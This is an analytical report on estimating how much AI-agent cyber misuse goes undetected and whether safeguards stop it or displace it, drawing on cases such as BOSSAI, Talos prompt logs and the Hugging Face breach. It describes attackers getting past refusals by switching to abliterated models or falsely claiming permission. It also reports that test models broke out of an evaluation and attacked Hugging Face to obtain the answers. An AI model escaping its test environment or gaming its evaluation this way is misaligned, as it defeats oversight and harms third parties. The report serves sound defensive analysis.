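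Google's November report likewise relied on an attacker's mistake. Help Net Security describes an exposed server with a program called exploit_agent, which compared web applications before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and wrote and launched an attack. The program was connected to several commercial and local models. It gave Google its first evidence of attackers finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved.

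Microsoft (2026) reports the largest number of all, more than 165 trillion security signals a day, but this measures how much data Microsoft examines, not how much misuse there is. According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), attackers got in through phishing in 23 percent of the intrusions that Microsoft's responders investigated in the year to June 2026, up from 7 percent a year earlier. AI may well have contributed to the rise, but the percentage includes all phishing, whether or not a model wrote the messages.

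Even a count of attacks that used AI would not show how many were carried out by agents. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* notes that a human is typically still in the loop.

| Company | What it counts or describes | Published figure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned accounts | 11.4 million, January–June 2026 | Includes violations that are not misuse |
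| Guru and colleagues, at Anthropic | Banned hacking accounts with enough detail to study | 832, March 2025–March 2026 | One person may have several accounts |
| OpenAI | Networks disrupted and reported | More than 40, February 2024–October 2025 | OpenAI chooses which to report |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Individual cases, including some that involve other companies' models | One AI-built attack on an unknown flaw, May 2026 | Cases are examples, not a sample |
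| Help Net Security, on Microsoft | Intrusions that Microsoft's responders investigated | 23% began with phishing, July 2025–June 2026 | Doesn't separate attacks that used AI |

These figures can't be added meaningfully, because they use different units and may count the same person more than once. An extortionist who used both ChatGPT and Claude could be counted as one network by OpenAI, ten banned accounts by Anthropic and one investigation by Microsoft.

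### From detections to a total

One way to think about the total is to follow an operation through the steps that lead to a ban. For a single provider,

share detected = coverage × share kept and linkable × share flagged × share confirmed

Coverage is the share of all misuse operations that send any traffic to the provider. Operations that use only self-hosted models or other companies' models reduce it. The share kept and linkable is the portion of covered operations for which the provider keeps and can link enough records to recognize the misuse. Zero retention, shared application keys and resellers reduce this share. The share flagged is the portion of kept and linkable operations that a classifier, a tip or an investigator brings to the provider's attention. The share confirmed is the portion of flagged operations that the provider establishes as misuse.

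Nobody has published these four shares. The table uses invented numbers, which seem plausible but have no data behind them.

| | More visible | Less visible |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Share kept and linkable | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Share flagged | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Share confirmed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share detected | 0.168 | 0.036 |
| Total operations if the provider detects 100 | About 600 | About 2,800 |

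The same 100 detections could therefore mean that the provider missed about 500 operations or about 2,700. Coverage is twice as high in one column as in the other, and the other shares differ by less, but because the formula multiplies them, the totals differ by a factor of almost five.

The multiplication also means that a very good classifier can't make up for low coverage. If only 30 percent of operations send any traffic to a provider, the provider can detect at most 30 percent of them.

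These shares are averages, and detection rates can differ greatly between operators. Suppose half of all operators are careless and a provider detects 30 percent of them, while the other half are careful and it detects 1 percent. It then detects 15.5 percent of operators overall, close to the more visible case in the table. But of every 100 operators it detects, about 97 are careless. The provider may learn very little from their methods, targets and skill about the careful half, which could include the spies and professional criminals it worries about most.

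The formula also helps in judging reports that a provider found nothing. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Claude Fable or Mythos models in the period its September 2026 threat report covers. If each operation had the same independent 16.8 percent chance of being detected, Anthropic would have had a 5 percent chance of missing all of 16 operations. If the chance of detection was only 3.6 percent, it would have been as likely to miss all of about 80. That summer Anthropic retained each piece of text from both models for 30 days, so its detection rate on them may have been better than either figure. The result is good evidence against hundreds of hacking operations on those models, but not against a handful.

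### Estimating a total from two lists

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish. Statisticians also use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of people in a population by comparing two incomplete lists of them.

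Suppose an AI company has a list of 200 hacking operations, and independent researchers have found 24 attack servers, each belonging to a different operation. Three of those 24 operations are also on the company's list, so the company has found 12.5 percent of them. If it found the same share of all operations, the total is 200 / 0.125 = 1,600.

Three more matches, for an overlap of 6, would halve the estimate to 800. Overlaps this small vary a lot by chance. If there really were 1,600 operations, the researchers would have about a 7 percent chance of finding 6 or more that were also on the company's list, and an 18 percent chance of finding one or none. One match would give an estimate of 4,800, and with no matches the formula would divide by zero.

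Longer lists would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not fix the deeper problems with applying the method to AI misuse.

Both lists must use the same unit, and providers mostly list accounts. If the 200 entries are accounts belonging to 50 operations, the estimate falls from 1,600 to 50 × 24 / 3 = 400. Some operations use their victims' accounts. Help Net Security describes s1ngularity, malware that spread through poisoned software packages in August 2025. It searched infected computers for coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and used any it found to look for passwords and keys. It leaked files from 225 victims. One such operation could show up at several providers under the names of many honest customers. A reseller's account, by contrast, may contain parts of many operations.

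Investigators can also fail to recognize a match. If they miss half of the real matches, the estimate doubles.

The method also assumes that an operation on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Careless operations are more likely than careful ones to be on both, because someone who leaves a server open may also use an AI account under their own name. Suppose there are 1,600 operations, 400 of them careless. The company finds 200 operations, including 160 careless ones, and the researchers find 24, including 20 careless ones. If the two searches are independent within each group, about 8 operations will be on both lists, nearly all of them careless. The method then gives an estimate of 200 × 24 / 8 = 600 operations, which is 1,000 too low.

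Sharing information can cause the same error. If the researchers tell the company about five servers and the company then finds the matching accounts, the overlap grows because of the tip. Such sharing helps catch attackers, but it makes estimates of how many there are less accurate.

Other kinds of dependence make the estimate too high. Many operators of exposed servers may use DeepSeek because Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to serve them. If so, an American company's list will contain few of the servers that researchers find. The overlap would be small in large part because the two lists cover different groups of people, but it would still produce an enormous estimate of the hidden population.

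With three or more lists, statisticians can detect and correct for some of this dependence. But more lists don't help count operations that cannot appear on any of them. A spy who runs a downloaded model on a private machine, leaves no server open and steals documents without the victim noticing will be on neither the company's list nor the researchers'. The figures of 200, 24 and 3 would be the same however many such spies there were.

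### What can serve as a minimum

A lower bound needs far fewer assumptions than an estimate of the total, because it counts only confirmed operations. If one list has 200 operations and another has 24, and nobody has compared them, there were at least 200, because the shorter list might contain nothing new. If a comparison finds three operations on both lists, there were at least 221.

The 832 accounts are the best starting point among real figures. In one year at one company, people used about 80 percent of them, or roughly 670, for malicious hacking with an agent, Claude Code. Even if each person had 29 accounts, like the person in Bangladesh, there would have been about 23 people. The real number is presumably much larger, since most people have little reason to open so many accounts. Anthropic also banned hacking accounts that the study left out, and people misusing other providers' models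 or self-hosted ones would add more.

This minimum is low for a technology that more than a billion people use, but a few operators can do a lot of damage. One Chinese-speaking operator used Cairn agents to break into more than 100 companies. Help Net Security reports that in several 2026 cases, Mandiant's clients paid for models that intruders were using through their cloud accounts. The charges passed $100,000 in a day in some of these cases and reached $1 million in the worst. These figures are minimums for the total harm, whether investigators have found most operations or hardly any.

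Setting a maximum for unobserved misuse is harder than setting a minimum. A huge amount of hidden extortion would probably come to light through complaints, payments and leaked data, even if nobody knew that agents were responsible, but a huge amount of espionage might not.

A minimum also can't show a trend. If Anthropic reports 1,500 accounts next year, that may be because there are more attackers or because its researchers had time to study more accounts.

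### What providers could publish

Providers could narrow the range considerably by publishing figures they already have or could collect. Four would be particularly useful: the share of traffic under zero retention, the time to detection, the source of each lead, and detection rates on planted test cases.

Publishing the share of traffic under zero data retention (ZDR) would give outsiders a first idea of how much activity a provider can't search later. The provider should report customer-held storage, such as Anthropic's EFS and OpenAI's PSP, separately from plain ZDR, because automated systems can still search at least some of the customer-held traffic. The share of traffic may also differ from the share of misuse. If banks and hospitals send most of the zero-retention traffic, for example, it might make up 40 percent of all requests but contain only 5 percent of the misuse. Providers should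 therefore also publish the number of confirmed misuse cases under each arrangement, though a low number could mean either that customers are honest or that detection is poor.

The useful figure is the time to detection, which runs from an operation's first harmful request to the provider's discovery of it. Public examples vary widely. Thieves used some stolen Claude keys for three weeks or a month, while a botnet in one of Mandiant's cases made millions of requests in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials. A median would be more informative than such examples, and the slowest cases would matter too. Suppose a provider deletes unflagged text after 30 days and finds a quarter of its known operations only in the last week of that period. It probably takes more than 30 days to find others, and by then it has deleted most of the evidence.

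A provider could report how many investigations began with its own classifiers and how many with a tip from a victim, a researcher or another AI company. Outside tips are especially valuable because the provider can use them to check its classifiers. Suppose 20 tips lead to accounts in the provider's records, and its classifiers had already flagged the accounts in 8 of those cases. That suggests the classifiers catch about 40 percent of such operations. This estimate is better than a guess, but the true share may be lower, since operators who are careless enough for outsiders to find may also be easier for classifiers to catch.

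**Planted tests.** A provider could hire testers to run imitation attacks through ordinary accounts, against computers set up for the purpose, without warning its investigators. Because the provider would know how many attacks took place, it could calculate what share the investigators detected. If they caught 50 out of 100, the detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably be between 40 and 60 percent. Some tests should use a single account, and others several accounts, a shared application key or a zero-retention contract. Comparing the detection rates would show how much each of these arrangements reduces detection.

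Testers can only imitate methods they know about, so their tests will probably make detection look better than it is. Publishing the results in detail could also help attackers choose the methods least likely to be detected. A provider could give the full results to an independent auditor and publish only a few broad figures some months later.

None of these disclosures would measure coverage. To measure it, someone would have to start from attacks found in other ways, such as through victims or seized servers, and work out which models the attackers used. If 9 of 24 attack servers had sent requests to a particular provider, that provider's coverage would be about 38 percent. With so few servers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19 to 59 percent. Even that range assumes the 24 are a fair sample, which exposed servers are not.

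Even so, a good figure for part of the formula would help, even if the rest remained uncertain. Suppose planted tests showed that a provider flags and confirms 40 percent of the operations for which it has adequate records, as in the more visible case in the table. If coverage were 0.3 and the provider kept linkable records of half the covered operations, 100 detections would imply about 1,700 operations instead of 2,800.

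## Whether safeguards stop misuse or move it

Suppose a provider tightens its safeguards and finds 80 percent less misuse the next year. Some of the people it used to catch may have given up, but others may be carrying on undetected or may have moved to a model the provider can't observe. All of them disappear from the provider's list of bans, though only those who gave up have stopped harming people.

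Offenders who are blocked may switch to another place, target or method. Criminologists call this displacement and have studied it for more than 30 years. Someone blocked from misusing an AI agent may switch to another company's model, a downloaded model or a method that needs no AI.

### How much harm remains

Count the harm that attackers would do without the new safeguards as 1. Then

remaining harm = share that stays + share that moves × relative effectiveness of the substitute

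Relative effectiveness is the harm an attacker does with the substitute, divided by the harm the same attacker would have done with the first provider's model without the new safeguards. Suppose all attackers are equally harmful, and 20 percent stay, 60 percent move and 20 percent give up. If the substitute is half as effective, the remaining harm is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the safeguards prevent half the harm. If it is 90 percent as effective, they prevent only 26 percent.

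| Relative effectiveness of the substitute | Remaining harm | Fall in harm | Fall in misuse of the first provider's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 26% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 20% | 80% |

A provider that looks only at its own models can't tell which row it is in. It also sees a smaller share of attackers than before. If all 100 attackers once used its models, only 20 of the 80 remaining attackers use them now.

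Some attackers do far more harm than others, and the least capable are probably the most likely to give up, because they can't install a model themselves. Suppose 80 novices do 1 unit of harm each and 20 skilled criminals do 16 units each, for a total of 400. If every novice gives up and every skilled criminal moves to a substitute that is 90 percent as effective, 288 units remain, so the safeguards have stopped 80 percent of the attackers but prevented only 28 percent of the harm.

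Moving to a private machine can increase the harm if it lets an operation last longer. An attacker whom the provider would have banned after two weeks might work half as fast there but continue for eight weeks, and so do twice as much damage. With a relative effectiveness of 2 and the original shares, total harm would rise by 40 percent. Harm could rise this way only where a ban would have interrupted the operation. Some of the ShinyHunters break-ins took a few hours, so a ban would probably have come too late to stop them.

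Safeguards can be worth having even if all misusers eventually switch to other models, because they give defenders time. Open-weight models are about six months behind the leading closed models at hacking, so restricting the closed models may give software makers that long to repair flaws before an unmonitored model can find them. The formula leaves out this delay because it compares harm at a single moment. It also leaves out progress in the models themselves. A substitute that is always half as effective as the best model will still do more damage each year if both keep improving.

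### The BOSSAI case

In the autumn of 2026, researchers at the security company Acronis found an attacker's working platform on what looked like a misconfigured development server. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the attacker's command history, hacking tools, credentials and victims' data. The researchers could therefore read both the refusals in the conversations and what the attacker did next.

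Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published on November 4, describes a system of 12 agents. Some built and maintained the infrastructure, while others scanned for weaknesses and attacked. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that the attacker had connected more than 10 AI models and could assign tasks through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE. The agents did not communicate with each other, so the attacker pasted one agent's output into another by hand.

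Commercial models helped build this infrastructure but refused every prompt aimed at finding or exploiting a vulnerability. Chinese models did the same and also lectured the attacker on cybercrime law. Several models asked for proof that the work was legal and refused to continue without it. Acronis doesn't know whether false proof would have changed their answers.

The attacker then switched to abliterated models and ran the attacking agents almost entirely on them. This setup worked less well and was short of computing power. The agents made frequent mistakes and produced more data than one person could easily handle. The attacker had told them not to ask for help, and they skipped some potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, because they classified those targets as out of scope.

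The agents still obtained data or access at about 10 organizations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, out of hundreds they targeted in 11 countries. They took emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei, including times, response types and street-level locations. At a company that supplies fire-dispatch technology, they logged in with a default password and reached at least 18 database tables. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* adds that they collected about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico and took data from three of the 45 Thai universities they had considered.

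In other attempts, a scanning tool reported a nonexistent critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response center, and the agents tried to guess logins for the national fire agency, with no confirmed success. It is less clear whether the attacker stole medical data. Acronis's summary says the attacker stole some, but The Hacker News points out that the detailed account of one Taipei patient platform says only that the records were exposed. That platform held heart readings and ambulance video from 2018, which anyone could open without a login.

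Many of the successes involved simple weaknesses, such as the default password and a common type of database flaw. A weak model may be nearly as effective as a strong one against targets like these, but the difference can be almost total against well-defended software. In the government tests described earlier, the leading American models fully exploited many flaws that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 could. How well a substitute works therefore depends on the target, so a single number can't describe its effectiveness against both neglected databases and up-to-date browsers.

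The attacker also kept using commercial models for construction while moving the attacks to abliterated ones. The commercial providers may have records of the construction, which looked ordinary, but none of the successful break-ins.

Acronis had been highly confident that the attacker was one person in Hualien, but Taiwanese investigators have since identified three suspected hackers. 聯合新聞網's *駭客AI入侵消防系統竊OHCA資訊 賣殯葬業者搶生意2人羈押獲准* reports that investigators searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan on November 12 and 13, and that a court ordered two of the three detained. 世界新聞網's *駭客竊OHCA救護資訊 賣殯葬業者助「搶屍」牟利* says that two of the suspects worked together and the third belonged to another group, so Acronis may have found only part of a larger business.

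Investigators allege that from April the hackers stole reports of cardiac arrests and other emergencies and sold them to funeral businesses, which could then reach bereaved families before their competitors. If this is true, the weaker models were good enough for a profitable crime. One funeral operator allegedly also listened to the fire department's radio channels, so someone who can't get this information with an agent may be able to get it without AI.

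### Other attackers who met a refusal

Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found a similar case in a collection of prompt logs that people had left on computers. A Spanish-speaking attacker had built an agent to find flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging app Telegram. The attacker spent a long time trying to overcome the first model's objections, then switched to an uncensored model, which complied. In at least one case, the agent copied an application's database of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records and prepared a withdrawal.

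Talos observes that the uncensored model worked quickly and effectively, while the attacker had wasted much effort on the censored one. But this compares the uncensored model with one that was refusing. Applying the formula requires comparing it with the censored model as it was before anyone added safeguards, and that comparison is much harder to find in an attacker's logs.

Most of the attackers in the Talos collection stayed where they were, apparently because the safeguards gave them little reason to leave. They often just said they had permission, and the model complied. One person, who already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, got a model to write a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object strongly only after it had delivered the basic program.

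Acronis and Talos thus give very different impressions of how well refusals work. They studied different people, and probably different models. Both depended on files that attackers left behind. Someone who gives up after one refusal leaves little to find, so investigators are more likely to learn about people who persisted. In the Hermes Agent case, OpenAI's refusals and ban probably helped push the attacker toward DeepSeek, but nobody knows how many others received the same refusals and stopped.

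Other people can now pay to avoid the shortage of computing power that the BOSSAI attacker faced. Gizmodo describes Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto whose latest model is based on GLM-5.3 but lacks many of the usual safeguards. The company advertises it for offensive hacking and security testing that other models refuse. Honest testers have good uses for it. If an attacker moves from a private machine to a hosted service like this, the provider could notice the misuse, but whether it does depends on how closely it looks.

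### No hacking cases on the strongest Claude models

Anthropic's September threat report describes only one case of misuse of Claude Fable or Mythos, and it involved distillation, not hacking. The other cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic notes that Fable and Mythos have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, so the lack of hacking cases might suggest that strong safeguards work.

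Limited access may explain much of this. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* notes that Anthropic first released Mythos only to a restricted group, to keep it from the wrong people. Fable reached the public on June 9, so it was available for at most the last 12 of the roughly 39 weeks the threat report covers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic found 20 hacking operations spread evenly over the 39 weeks, and that without effective safeguards, a tenth of those in the 12 weeks when Fable was available would have used it. Anthropic would then expect to find 20 × 12/39 × 0.1, or about 0.6, Fable cases, and the chance of finding none would be 54 percent. If a third would have used Fable, the chance falls to 13 percent. Finding no cases is therefore mild evidence that the safeguards made a difference, and the evidence is stronger if more attackers would otherwise have used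 Fable.

Lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the distillation case did get access to one of these models. Some criminals also want the strongest models badly enough to try to steal access, as GTG-50020 did.

Attackers may have switched to another model after Fable refused their requests. Many could have chosen Opus, from the same company. Anthropic is well placed to check this by looking at what accounts did after its classifiers blocked them on Fable. If most sent the same request to Opus within the hour, the safeguards mainly moved misuse to a weaker model. Deterrence would be a better explanation if most stopped, although some may have opened an account with another company.

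Anthropic may also have missed some cases. Some of the thieves it caught had been using stolen keys for weeks, so an operation that began in August could easily have gone unnoticed until after the report. Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a novice might give up, an extortionist might settle for Opus, and a spy might still be using Fable undetected.

### What criminologists have found

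Police face a similar uncertainty when they put better locks or cameras on one street, because burglars can walk to the next. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. Of the 574 observations in those evaluations of whether crime had moved, 26 percent showed displacement. Another 27 percent showed the opposite, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell outside the area or category that the measure targeted. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction.

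The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and it recommends using these figures only as a general guide. The 26 percent is the share of observations with signs of displacement, not the share of criminals who moved. It can't replace the 60 percent in the formula, because displacement might involve a few burglars in one observation and nearly all of them in another.

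*Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) came to a similar conclusion about police work concentrated on small areas. It found that crime was far from certain to move to nearby areas, and that those areas were more likely to benefit from the policing.

Diffusion could happen with AI too. Someone Claude refuses might assume that every other company's model will also refuse, or worry that the companies share users' names. But trying another model takes very little effort, whereas a burglar has to learn about a new neighborhood.

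Online crime is a closer comparison. In 2019, Ben Collier, Daniel Thomas, Richard Clayton and Alice Hutchings studied police action against booters, websites that overload a victim's internet connection for a small fee. Closing individual booters reduced attacks only briefly. An FBI operation against many of them in December 2018 reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Customers could have switched to a surviving site, but for a while many apparently didn't. The researchers could tell because they counted attacks as well as activity on the booters, so their data still included customers who switched sites.

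The results for drug markets are less encouraging. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni studied Operation Onymous, which closed several online drug markets in November 2014. Many dealers retired soon afterward, but those who remained adapted. The effect was limited in time and scope, and prices did not rise.

These studies are good evidence against assuming that all misuse moves elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about how much of it moves, because AI agents differ from burglaries and booters. Police can close a new booter when it opens, but nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. An attacker who settles for an open-weight model can also download a better one later, whereas the houses on a burglar's next street don't keep getting easier to rob. Scaffolds such as PentAGI already support many models, so switching may take only a change of settings.

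Safeguards may stop people who cannot easily switch to another model. Running a large model themselves requires expensive hardware, and a small one may not be able to do the job. Many people who use an agent for crime may also resemble the customers of booters (DDoS-for-hire services), who wanted an easy service and had little skill of their own. But a professional extortionist who expects a large ransom has good reason to spend a week setting up a substitute.

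### Defenders also move

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). They first used commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face doesn't name the commercial models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

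Because of a safeguard meant for attackers, the victim company's staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on the company's own infrastructure. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left the company's systems.

Hugging Face did not yet know which models had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the incident had happened during one of its model evaluations. According to ITPro, the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced refusals for a test of hacking ability. They broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the test's answers. Nobody had told them to attack the company, so this was not misuse as this report uses the term. But the defenders had to work from the same kind of evidence a criminal would have left.

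Refusals that slow down defenders reduce the benefit of safeguards. Suppose safeguards cut the harm from attacks to 74 percent of its former level, as in the example with a 90 percent effective substitute. If they also slow defenders enough that each attack does 10 percent more damage, total harm is 0.74 × 1.1, or about 81 percent of its former level. If each attack does 35 percent more damage, the benefit is gone. Nobody has measured this effect, and a company can't tell from its own experience which number is closer.

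Providers can reduce the problem by checking who their customers are. After the incident, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program so that Hugging Face could use OpenAI's models for defense. Such a program helps organizations that join in advance, but a small company that has just discovered an intrusion may not have time to apply. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run in-house before an incident. It also says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

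### The dispute over open weights

Within days, the Hugging Face breach became part of an argument about whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers. On July 24, a coalition of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. The coalition began with 76 companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and the letter had more than 270 signatories by August 3. On July 27, NVIDIA and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open defensive tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter the same day without naming the Alliance.

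The two sides agree on several points. The letter's signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. In NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the Alliance acknowledges the risk of misuse and says the world needs both closed and open models. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models. He adds that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

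They disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from capable open models. The Alliance argues that determined attackers will seek out powerful AI whether or not developers keep weights closed, so defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. It cites Hugging Face as proof. The letter's signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that more people can find and fix problems when the weights are open.

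Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. The Alliance mostly discusses software, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours. Both could be right about their own examples. But even in software, an attacker can use a flaw before everyone has installed the repair, as Epoch AI's researchers showed with GLM-5.3 and Firefox.

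Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He also supports restrictions on chip exports to China and action against large-scale distillation. The Alliance favors rigorous evaluation too, but opposes blanket restrictions and wants regulators to treat open models as defensive assets. A failed test is harder to fix for an open model. The developer of a closed model can add classifiers or limit access, while the developer of an open one may have to retrain it or keep the weights private. Amodei hopes that new training methods can make open models safer, and says effective testing would have to be global and include China. If it covered only some countries, attackers could use models from the others.

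Both sides also have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a company's source of income can help predict its position. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But OpenAI, which also sells access to closed models, signed the letter, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain the companies' positions.

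The Hugging Face case supports the Alliance's claim that defenders need models that won't refuse to read an attacker's commands. It is weaker evidence that those models must be open. A trusted access program might also have met the need, although using one would have sent the stolen credentials outside the company. BOSSAI supports Amodei's concern about models that nobody can monitor or withdraw. But the attacker was already using downloaded models, and testing new models before release would not have taken away the ones already in use.
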